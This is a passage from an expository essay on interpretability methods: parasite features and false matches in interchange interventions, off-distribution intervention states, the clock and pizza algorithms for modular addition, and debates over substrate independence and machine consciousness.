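Sutter and colleagues' *Parasite Features* describes false matches that need no ignored directions, although its opening thought experiment does include one. In that experiment, an English language model continues "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". It also writes "is" after "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter", because gender doesn't affect the verb. A copy of the model has one extra unit, G, which is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one. G has no outgoing connections, so the copy behaves exactly like the original.

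Suppose the model also has a direction P for grammatical number. P is −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones, and the model writes "is" when P is below −0.5 and "are" when it is above 0.5. An invertible linear map lets us describe the state by G and P − G instead of G and P. For "the man", these are −1 and 0. If we copy G = 1 from "the woman" and keep P − G at 0, P rises to 1 and the model writes "are". The subject's gender then seems to control the verb's number, though nothing in the model uses G.

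Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It joins a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs by some property, to a steering direction, which changes the output, although the model doesn't connect the two. Real models contain many directions that separate inputs by properties irrelevant to the task, so a parasite feature doesn't require an added unit. Later layers may use these directions for other purposes, and the steering direction may be active all the time. Sutter and colleagues therefore treat Makelov and colleagues' illusions as a special case of parasite features.

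They prove when a linear map can make such a connection. Suppose the two groups of inputs lie above d and below −d along the discriminative direction, and the model gives one answer above s and the other below −s along the steering direction. Let m be the furthest that any ordinary state lies from 0 along the steering direction, g the smallest distance from an ordinary state to either threshold, and w the widest spread within one group along the discriminative direction. If the two directions are not parallel, a suitable map exists whenever

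g / w > (m + s) / 2d.

When the directions are perpendicular, the map shifts the steering value by λ times the difference between source and base along the discriminative direction. Every swap between groups must change the answer, so λ × 2d must be at least m + s. Swaps within a group must leave the answer unchanged, so λ × w must be less than g. In the example, m is 1, and s and g are both 0.5. If G always lies between 0.9 and 1.1 or between −1.1 and −0.9, then d is 0.9, w is 0.2, and any λ between about 0.83 and 2.5 works, including the value of 1 used in the map above.

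A rotation can't amplify a difference, so it needs the groups to be farther apart, with d greater than m + s, and the spread within each group to be limited. Copying the sum G + P from "the woman" would raise P only to 0, leaving the model undecided. If the two values of G were −2 and 2, the same rotation would raise P to 1.

The theorem needs an assumption that Sutter and colleagues don't list. Their proof shows that swaps within a group leave the model's answer unchanged, but that answer matches the algorithm's only if the two already agree without any swap. The gender algorithm outputs "are" after "the woman", but the model outputs "is". No map can change that, because copying a state into itself changes nothing. The gender algorithm therefore fails for the same reason as the algorithms matched to untrained networks, and checking the model's ordinary accuracy would reveal this. A parasite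 is harder to spot when the proposed algorithm gives the right answers.

### A carry that can be worth seven

Sutter and colleagues searched for parasites with maps slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotated the whole state and then applied an invertible linear map to two of the coordinates. In a Pythia model with 1 billion weights, these maps let gender steer the verb more strongly than rotations did on held-out sentences. In Qwen2, with 1.5 billion weights, the best swap made the intended verb form about 17 times likelier relative to the other, compared with about 8 times for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map made the intended form 12 or 13 times likelier, and the rotations may have found parasites too.

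Those matches mislead no one, because nobody would propose that gender controls number. A carry in addition, however, is what a researcher would look for. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark includes one, and researchers using rotations had failed to find it in Llama 3.1, which adds two-digit numbers correctly 99.1 per cent of the time. For example, 27 + 64 needs a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't, so copying the carry from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. With the more flexible maps, such swaps worked on new sums.

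But Sutter and colleagues also trained maps for carries worth each amount from 1 to 9. Copying a carry of 7, for example, would change the answer by 7, turning 91 into 84. Each amount worked on at least 96.6 per cent of swaps. Since the method finds a carry of 7, which Llama doesn't use, about as easily as a carry of 10, its success with 10 is weak evidence that Llama uses the variable it found.

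They then removed the two dimensions the map had picked out. Accuracy fell only to 98.8 per cent, compared with an average of 99.1 per cent when they removed random pairs of dimensions. They acknowledge that this isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

They also moved states around within the two dimensions and recorded the output at each point. For genuine subject-verb agreement, singular subjects lie in the region where the model writes singular verbs, and plural subjects in the plural region. Sums with and without a carry also form two separate groups, but both lie in a region where the answer doesn't change. The regions where the answer rises or falls by 10 lie in a direction perpendicular to the line between the groups. So the difference between sums with and without a carry doesn't by itself move the model towards a different answer. Llama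 may still represent the carry in some form that these maps can't capture.

### States that ordinary runs do not reach

When we copied the sum in the first example, V became 2, although V is 0 on every input. The sum was 5 on the source, so an input can produce the copied value, but no input can produce the state that combines it with the base's difference. Wu and colleagues' claim that interchange interventions stay, by construction, among the states that inputs can produce is therefore true here only of the copied value.

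Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that several common interventions put networks into states outside the natural distribution, the range of states that ordinary inputs produce. They call the divergence harmless if later layers ignore it and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways, though whether it does harm also depends on what the researcher is claiming. They reduced both kinds by directly minimising divergence along the causally relevant dimensions, but only in simple settings. They have no principled way to tell the two kinds apart. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), this is difficult partly because nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason.

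How far an intervention takes the network from its ordinary states doesn't determine whether the output changes. If the inputs run from 0 to 10, setting U to 100 takes the network far from its ordinary states but leaves the output unchanged. Setting V to 0.5 is a much smaller departure, but it adds 1 to the output.

One could admit every possible intervention. The strong abstraction that Sutter and colleagues define in their earlier paper on non-linear maps, following Beckers and Halpern, already admits every intervention on the algorithm. If we also admit every possible value of the network's units, the hand-built network no longer implements the circuit that compares pairs, because it gives the wrong answer when H1 and H2 are both 1. Few trained networks would pass this stricter test. It also would not exclude the sum U + V, which gives the predicted answer whatever value we set it to.

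A narrower option is to allow an intervention only if some input produces the resulting state. This excludes the swap of U + V, but it also excludes interventions that we need. In the two-digit adder, it would discard the 32 combinations of base and source that make the low digit and the carry both 1, including all 8 that the lookup table could not match. With a suitable way of choosing rows, the table would then score 100 per cent. The rule also would not exclude the gender parasite, because after the swap G and P are both 1, as they are for "The women next to the counter".

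Admitting only normal operation, with no interventions inside the network, is no better. It would leave us with only correlations, and idle variables such as D1 in M* would count as in use.

So the problem can't lie in the resulting state alone, and it seems more useful to look at how the intervention produces its effect. When we force the carry to 1 in 3 + 2, the state is new, but the adder uses the carry just as it does in 1 + 3. Swapping U + V changes the output only through V, which does nothing in ordinary runs. If we hold V at 0 during the swap, the output stays at 1. V resembles Olympia's idle copies of Klara, and *The Causal History of Computational Activity* drew a similar distinction in that case, based on whether the input is an active cause.

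Holding idle parts still would not help with the gender parasite, because P is active in every sentence. But gender does not affect P. Changing "man" to "woman" in the text leaves P the same, whereas changing "key" to "keys" moves it from −1 to 1. We could therefore require that changing the variable through the input moves the state in the direction that produces the effect. This still assumes that we know which directions to treat as separate, so it doesn't settle the disagreement about S, D and W.

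### What the checks catch

Researchers have proposed several practical checks, and each misses something.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Test the map on new inputs | Maps that fit only their training examples | The direction in GPT-2's block and Llama's false carry |
| Copy the whole component | Components that contribute nothing, such as GPT-2's block | Parasites in the residual stream, where copying everything also carries over the source's other information |
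| Remove the part that later layers ignore | Directions that depend on that part | Parasites whose discriminative direction later layers do read |
| Delete the dimensions and compare with random ones | Variables that the model can do without | Variables that matter but that the model can replace, which look unused |
| Fit an absurd algorithm with the same kind of map | Kinds of map that are too flexible | Whether one particular match is genuine |

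Testing on new inputs helps less here than it did against the flexible maps for names, because the false matches depend on general features of the network's geometry. Makelov and colleagues tested their direction on new names, objects, places and sentence patterns.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares the effect of a learned direction with the effect of copying the whole state. This comparison doesn't establish whether a direction belongs to the variable. One direction looks suspicious because its effect is 46.7 per cent, while copying the whole state has an effect of −8 per cent. But the direction that Makelov and colleagues defend also has a larger effect than copying the whole state, at 140.7 per cent against 123.6 per cent.

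Deleting too few dimensions can give misleading results. In the first example, setting the sum to 0 while keeping the difference makes the output 0, as though the network relied on the sum. This happens because the deletion activates V. Setting both U and V to 0 does not change the output. Sutter and colleagues avoided this problem by deleting both dimensions that their map had joined.

Makelov and colleagues recommended working in the residual stream, where the idle-block problem is less likely because no signal can bypass the stream. But Sutter and colleagues found both their agreement parasites and the false carry there, which weakens the recommendation, at least for maps that can stretch.

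The best evidence for the learned direction that carries the order of the names came from other parts of GPT-2. Makelov and colleagues worked out which direction the later heads are most sensitive to, without using the learned one, and found that the two had a similarity of 0.78, where 1 means identical and random directions score about 0.03. They also found that the heads in layers 7 and 8 write to the learned direction. Both findings depended on earlier research that identified which heads send the signal and which receive it.

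## Several networks that do modular addition: one algorithm in different systems

Researchers know much more about small networks trained to add modulo a prime number than about GPT-2. Several groups have worked out how such networks get their answers, but they disagree about whether different networks run the same algorithm.

Modular addition is addition in which the numbers wrap around, as on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Addition modulo 59 uses the numbers 0 to 58, so 40 + 30 gives 11.

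Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got these pairs right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100 per cent, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. They concluded from the trained network's weights and activity that it adds in four steps.

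1. Place each input on a circle. The number a goes to the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and the network stores cos(wa) and sin(wa). It does the same for b.
2. Combine the two angles, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching formula for the sine.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.
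4. Repeat this for several values of k, called frequencies, and add up the scores.

With a single circle, the right answer scores only slightly higher than the next best answers. With k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. The gap is larger with several circles, because an answer that is close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another. This network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

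Nanda and colleagues tested this account with interventions. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss sharply, but removing all the other frequencies lowered it by 70 per cent. Deleting the ten hidden-layer directions that carry the sines and cosines raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.7 from giving every answer the same probability.

### The clock and the pizza

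In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this algorithm the clock and described a second one. They trained two transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which lets a network multiply quantities from different inputs, as step 2 requires. The other's attention gave both inputs equal weight, so it could only average their positions on the circle.

The average is enough to find the sum. On a clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees, measured clockwise from 12. Their midpoint lies close to the centre, at 15 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 30 degrees, which is 1 o'clock, the correct sum. Every pair of numbers that adds up to 1 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre. The area around each such line forms a pair of opposite slices, which gives the algorithm its name, "pizza". The network only has to find the slice that contains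 the midpoint, which it can do by taking absolute values.

The pizza algorithm has difficulty with numbers on opposite sides of the dial. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock face, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. On a dial with 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The formulas for the scores reflect this:

clock score for c = cos(w(a + b − c))

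pizza score for c = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest at the right answer. But the extra factor in the pizza score is 1 when the inputs are equal and 0.027 when they are as far apart as possible. At that distance, a small error elsewhere in the network can change the answer.

To see how each network uses its circles, Zhong and colleagues replaced each number's stored position with the part of it that lies on one or a few circles.

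| | Ordinary attention | Equal attention |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with three circles | 100% | 91.4% |
| Accuracy with one circle | Does not depend on a − b | Falls to zero for some values of a − b |
| Distance irrelevance (low if the right answer's score depends on a − b) | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Similarity of the output's response to small changes in a and in b | 33% | 99% |

The first two rows come from the intervention, and the third comes from recording the scores on ordinary runs. Isolating a circle reveals the pizza algorithm's weak pairs because the other circles normally make up for them. Zhong and colleagues found networks that ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm at once. Changing a network's width or attention strength could abruptly switch it from one algorithm to the other.

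### Reasons to count them as one

The circles appear in nearly all such networks. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes them as a consistent finding across studies, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses them in two-layer networks without attention, and *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports a similar pattern in recurrent networks.

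McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks, pizzas and networks without attention all run a single abstract algorithm, which approximates the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. One can therefore add modulo 91 by adding the remainders modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately.

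A prime modulus has no such divisors, but a wave can group numbers in a similar way. With 66 numbers on the dial, a unit whose activity rises and falls 11 times around it responds equally to 0, 6, 12 and so on, which all have the same remainder after division by 6. With 67 numbers, the same wave responds almost equally to them. Each frequency narrows the answer to a group of numbers that produce similar responses, and several frequencies together identify it. McCracken and colleagues prove that few are needed. By their formula, if the right answer's total score is 5, five random frequencies modulo 59 have at least a 90 per cent chance of putting it more than 0.5 ahead of every other answer. In networks without attention, they could replace every unit's input with simple waves and keep 100 per cent accuracy. In transformers, the later layers needed an extra kind of wave.

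Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and conclude that the clock does not occur in practice. They start from the finding that a unit in the first hidden layer receives approximately cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), where φ and ψ are fixed for that unit. If φ and ψ are equal, this is

(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ,

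which depends on the inputs only through the two sums in brackets. These sums give the midpoint of the two positions. In hundreds of trained networks, φ and ψ were usually close to equal whether or not attention was uniform. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also downloaded a network that Zhong and colleagues had classified as a clock and found that two dimensions accounted for over 99 per cent of the variation in the units' inputs at one frequency. Plotted in those dimensions, the inputs formed the pizza's disc.

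A third kind of network, which receives the two inputs side by side, keeps all four sines and cosines separate. Adding them in pairs leaves the disc, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues see the two shapes as versions of one structure.

Their finding undermines the claim that one of Zhong and colleagues' networks multiplies and the other averages. But the two networks still responded differently when Zhong and colleagues isolated a circle. Both findings could be right if the layers after the midpoint correct for distance in one network but not in the other. Whether that difference makes them two algorithms depends on how much detail an algorithm includes.

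### One high-level model for two systems

Multiple realizability is the thesis that things of different physical kinds can have the same functional or mental state. As Bishop and Nasuto summarise it, Putnam argued that different hardware can realize the same Turing machine and different organisms can realize the same psychological state, with pain as his main example. He thought the best explanation was that Turing machines specify the relevant states.

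Causal abstraction gives a formal version of the part about machines. Let L1 and L2 be causal models of two systems and H the causal model of an algorithm. Relative to a class of permitted maps, the systems realize one algorithm if the class contains maps τ1 and ω1 for the first system, and τ2 and ω2 for the second, such that

τ1(Run(L1, i)) = Run(H, ω1(i)) and τ2(Run(L2, j)) = Run(H, ω2(j))

for every intervention i on L1 and j on L2 under consideration. No map leads from L1 to L2, so neither system has to be an abstraction of the other.

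Ideal versions of the clock and the pizza, with modulus 5 and frequencies 1 and 2, illustrate this. The base is 0 + 0 and the source is 1 + 0. We copy only the second circle's state from the source, so the first circle favours the answer 0 and the second favours 1. The scores are as follows.

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 0.19 | **1.31** | −1.62 | −0.50 | 0.62 |
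| Pizza | **0.75** | 0.62 | −1.06 | −0.71 | 0.40 |

The clock outputs 1, but the pizza outputs 0 because 1 and 0 are far apart on the second circle, which makes the pizza's signal there weak. If the source is 3 + 3, which is also 1 modulo 5, the inputs are equal and the pizza outputs 1 as well. So for the pizza, "set the second circle's sum to 1" is ambiguous, as setting total cholesterol was. The two ideal algorithms fit four high-level models differently.

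| Variables between the inputs and the answer | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fits | Fits |
| One variable for the sum | Fits | Fits |
| A sum for each circle, all with equal weight | Fits | Does not fit |
| A midpoint for each circle | Does not fit | Fits |

These verdicts assume that we may merge values but not translate variables. The last row fails for the clock because its later steps do not depend on a midpoint's distance from the centre, while the pizza's do. The clock and the pizza are the same algorithm at the level of the first two rows but different algorithms at the level of the last two, where neither is an abstraction of the other.

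The second row is a weak basis for calling the networks the same, since copying the sum copies the whole answer. Any network that adds correctly and passes all its information through one layer would fit this model. McCracken and colleagues want something more informative, and they compare their abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, a method of searching a graph that programmers can write with either a linked list or a queue. But their description does not specify how to weigh the circles when they conflict, as a causal model must. It therefore corresponds to a family of models, and two networks may each fit a model in the family without any informative model that abstracts both. McCracken and colleagues accept that the similarity of two networks depends on the level of abstraction.

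Which algorithm a network counts as running depends as much on the maps we permit as on the level of detail. If we permit every map, then by the triviality theorem any network that adds correctly and meets the theorem's other assumptions runs both the clock and pizza algorithms, so it would make no sense to ask which one it runs.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva, March 2026) proposes a way to test whether two networks share an algorithm when nobody knows what the algorithm is. Sun and Toneva count two descriptions of networks as equivalent if the same networks fit both. Like Geiger and colleagues, they define equivalence relative to a class of permitted maps, because without that restriction the definition allows absurd equivalences.

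The test makes variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect its behaviour on the task. It then compares a network's internal states with those of its own variant and those of the other network. Two sets of states are similar if linear maps can turn each into the other. The score is 1 if the variant and the other network are equally likely to be closer, and 0 if the variant is always closer.

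Sun and Toneva wrote by hand six algorithms that check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks for each. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 against one another on average, while sorting and duplicate-finding algorithms scored 0.01. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, Pythia and GPT-2 models scored 0.73 and 0.92 within their own families and 0.13 across them, which agrees with earlier work on how they do the task.

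The method lets researchers study a small model and apply the result to a large one, but they must still choose the level of detail. They have to find the irrelevant parts first, and the method treats linear similarity as a sign of a shared algorithm. On modular addition, it would probably separate the disc from the four separate sines and cosines, because a linear map leads from the four to the disc but not back. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count the two as one structure for the same reason, because the disc is a projection of the four.

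### What we can ignore about the material

Substrate independence is the claim that a system's material affects what it computes only by affecting which causal model it satisfies. If someone replaced a calculator's transistors with relays that responded in the same way, the calculator would still add by carrying.

This is stronger than multiple realizability. Fuentes, in *Computational Systems as Higher-order Mechanisms*, illustrates the difference with an example from Piccinini. People can build a mousetrap from a spring, a laser and a cage, or a covered hole, but all of these must act on a mouse. A device that raises one number to the power of another need not act on any particular kind of thing, because the numbers themselves can be voltages, gears or anything else with enough distinct states. Corey Maley has objected that a lock would then compute too, since it responds only to the shape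 of a key.

Fuentes also proposes deciding which details to leave out by describing mechanisms in terms of basic components that many systems share, such as logic gates, so that a few components explain as much as possible. Two mechanisms are then of the same type if they have the same components, doing the same things and interacting in the same way. By this standard, the ideal clock and pizza are different types, because the clock multiplies and the pizza takes absolute values.

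Woodward's notion of conditional irrelevance makes the question of detail more precise. Once we fix the value of a high-level variable, the remaining low-level detail is conditionally irrelevant to an effect if changing it makes no difference to that effect. When an ideal pizza network runs without intervention, the direction of a midpoint determines which answer scores highest, so the midpoint's distance from the centre is conditionally irrelevant to the answer. The distance does affect how large the highest score is, and it becomes relevant to the answer if we swap a single circle.

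The equation for exact transformations imposes the same condition, because merged low-level states must have the same effects on the high-level variables. A cause is proportional to its effect when it leaves out all the irrelevant detail and nothing else. In Yablo's example, a bird pecks because the target is red. "Crimson" would be too specific and "coloured" too general, just as "the sum" is too general for a pizza network with a swapped circle.

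Whether a physical detail matters depends on the effect we are considering. The algorithm for modular addition doesn't specify time or energy, so a device that takes a minute and one that takes a microsecond can both run it. The time taken doesn't change the answer, but it matters if the answer controls a car's brakes. The energy used affects the device's battery and the temperature of the room. We can add time or energy to the high-level model, but fewer materials will then satisfy it. Timing can also determine whether a device computes at all. The latch made of two gates, for example, stored a bit only if the pulse lasted long enough.

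### Whether the same organisation is enough for a mind

Applied to minds, substrate independence is the claim that once we fix the right high-level variables, the remaining physical detail is conditionally irrelevant to experience. Chalmers defends a version he calls organizational invariance, which holds that any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organization have qualitatively identical experiences.

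In his best-known argument, Chalmers imagines replacing someone's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to signals exactly as the neurons did. The person's behaviour never changes. If their experience faded along the way, the person would go on sincerely reporting bright colours while seeing only dim ones, although nothing in their reasoning had gone wrong. Chalmers finds that very implausible.

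He needs an argument of this kind because an experiment would not help. We can test whether a midpoint's distance is irrelevant to a sum by changing the distance and reading the answer. But if we change the material of a brain and preserve its functional organisation, the person's reports will stay the same whether or not the experience does, because reports are among the effects of that organisation. Someone who doubts that experience depends on organisation alone will not accept the reports as evidence that the experience stayed the same.

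The principle also depends on how much detail counts as "fine-grained". The clock and the pizza have the same organisation if one variable for the sum is enough, but not if each circle needs its own variable. Nobody thinks that a network that adds modulo 59 is conscious, but a functionalist has to choose a level of detail for brains too.

Alexander Lerchner (2026) argues that no level of description settles what a system computes. He calls it the "abstraction fallacy" to treat an abstract computational description as an intrinsic physical process. As Ma and Kanai report his argument, the same changing voltage could stand for Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, for the symphony inverted and played backwards, or for stock-market prices. Nothing physical favours one reading, so the computation depends on a "mapmaker" who assigns the symbols. He concludes that computation presupposes consciousness and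 so cannot produce it.

Lerchner argues that connecting the computer to a body does not help. A robot's sensors turn light and pressure into voltages, and a converter that someone has calibrated turns these into digits. The program handles only the digits. He does not restrict consciousness to living things, though, and allows that an engineer might build a system with the necessary physical dynamics.

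The modular addition networks show how much of this argument a functionalist can accept. If we rename every number t as 2t modulo 59, in both the inputs and the answers, the same network still adds, since 3 + 4 = 7 becomes 6 + 8 = 14. Any multiplier from 1 to 58 works, so nothing in the network determines which number a state stands for. But renaming t as t + 1 fails, because 3 + 4 = 7 would become 4 + 5 = 8. The arrangement of the states on a dial doesn't depend on the names, and we can discover it by intervening on the network.

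Ma and Kanai's defence of functionalism relies on this kind of difference. They hold that an observer chooses the names of a system's states but not its organisation, and conclude that Lerchner's argument works only against theories that tie consciousness to names.

They therefore set two requirements for any computational property that could matter to consciousness. It must survive every renaming that preserves the system's structure, and it must consist in how the system's variables constrain one another when someone intervenes. They regard both as necessary but do not claim they are sufficient.

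Kanai and Ma use the same approach to answer the objection that a simulated brain is no more conscious than simulated water is wet. In earlier work, they identified a system's states by how it would respond to every possible future input. This made a lookup table equivalent to a brain with the same responses, so they now also include the effects of internal interventions. They argue that if consciousness depends only on this richer organisation, anything that has the organisation has the same consciousness, including a simulation. Someone who denies this must say which relevant structure the simulation lacks.

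Integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the causal powers of a system's physical parts, offers one answer. In 2024, Findlay and colleagues used the theory to argue that an ordinary computer could reproduce everything another system does and still not share its experience. In terms of causal abstraction, they treat the hardware's causal model as the relevant one, and the simulated system's model as an abstraction that omits what matters for consciousness.

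Bishop and Nasuto argue instead that consciousness depends on intrinsically organised physical dynamics grounded in metabolism. They think that locating a computation in neural mechanisms does not give its states any significance for the system itself, or any standard by which things can go well or badly for the system. They add that a weather model may forecast a storm correctly but is not a storm. The comparison is fair for storms, because their wetness depends on material that the model leaves out. It does not show that consciousness also depends on such material, which is the point in dispute.

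Their own position also requires ignoring some physical detail, because they leave open the possibility of artificial consciousness. If a machine with an artificial metabolism could be conscious, then some differences between its chemistry and ours would not matter to experience. Kanai and Ma could reply that we should add the way metabolism is organised to the high-level model. A computer simulation might then qualify if its own physical states constrained one another in the required way. Bishop and Nasuto would presumably answer that a living cell needs its metabolism to stay in existence, whereas nothing in the computer needs the simulated metabolism for that.
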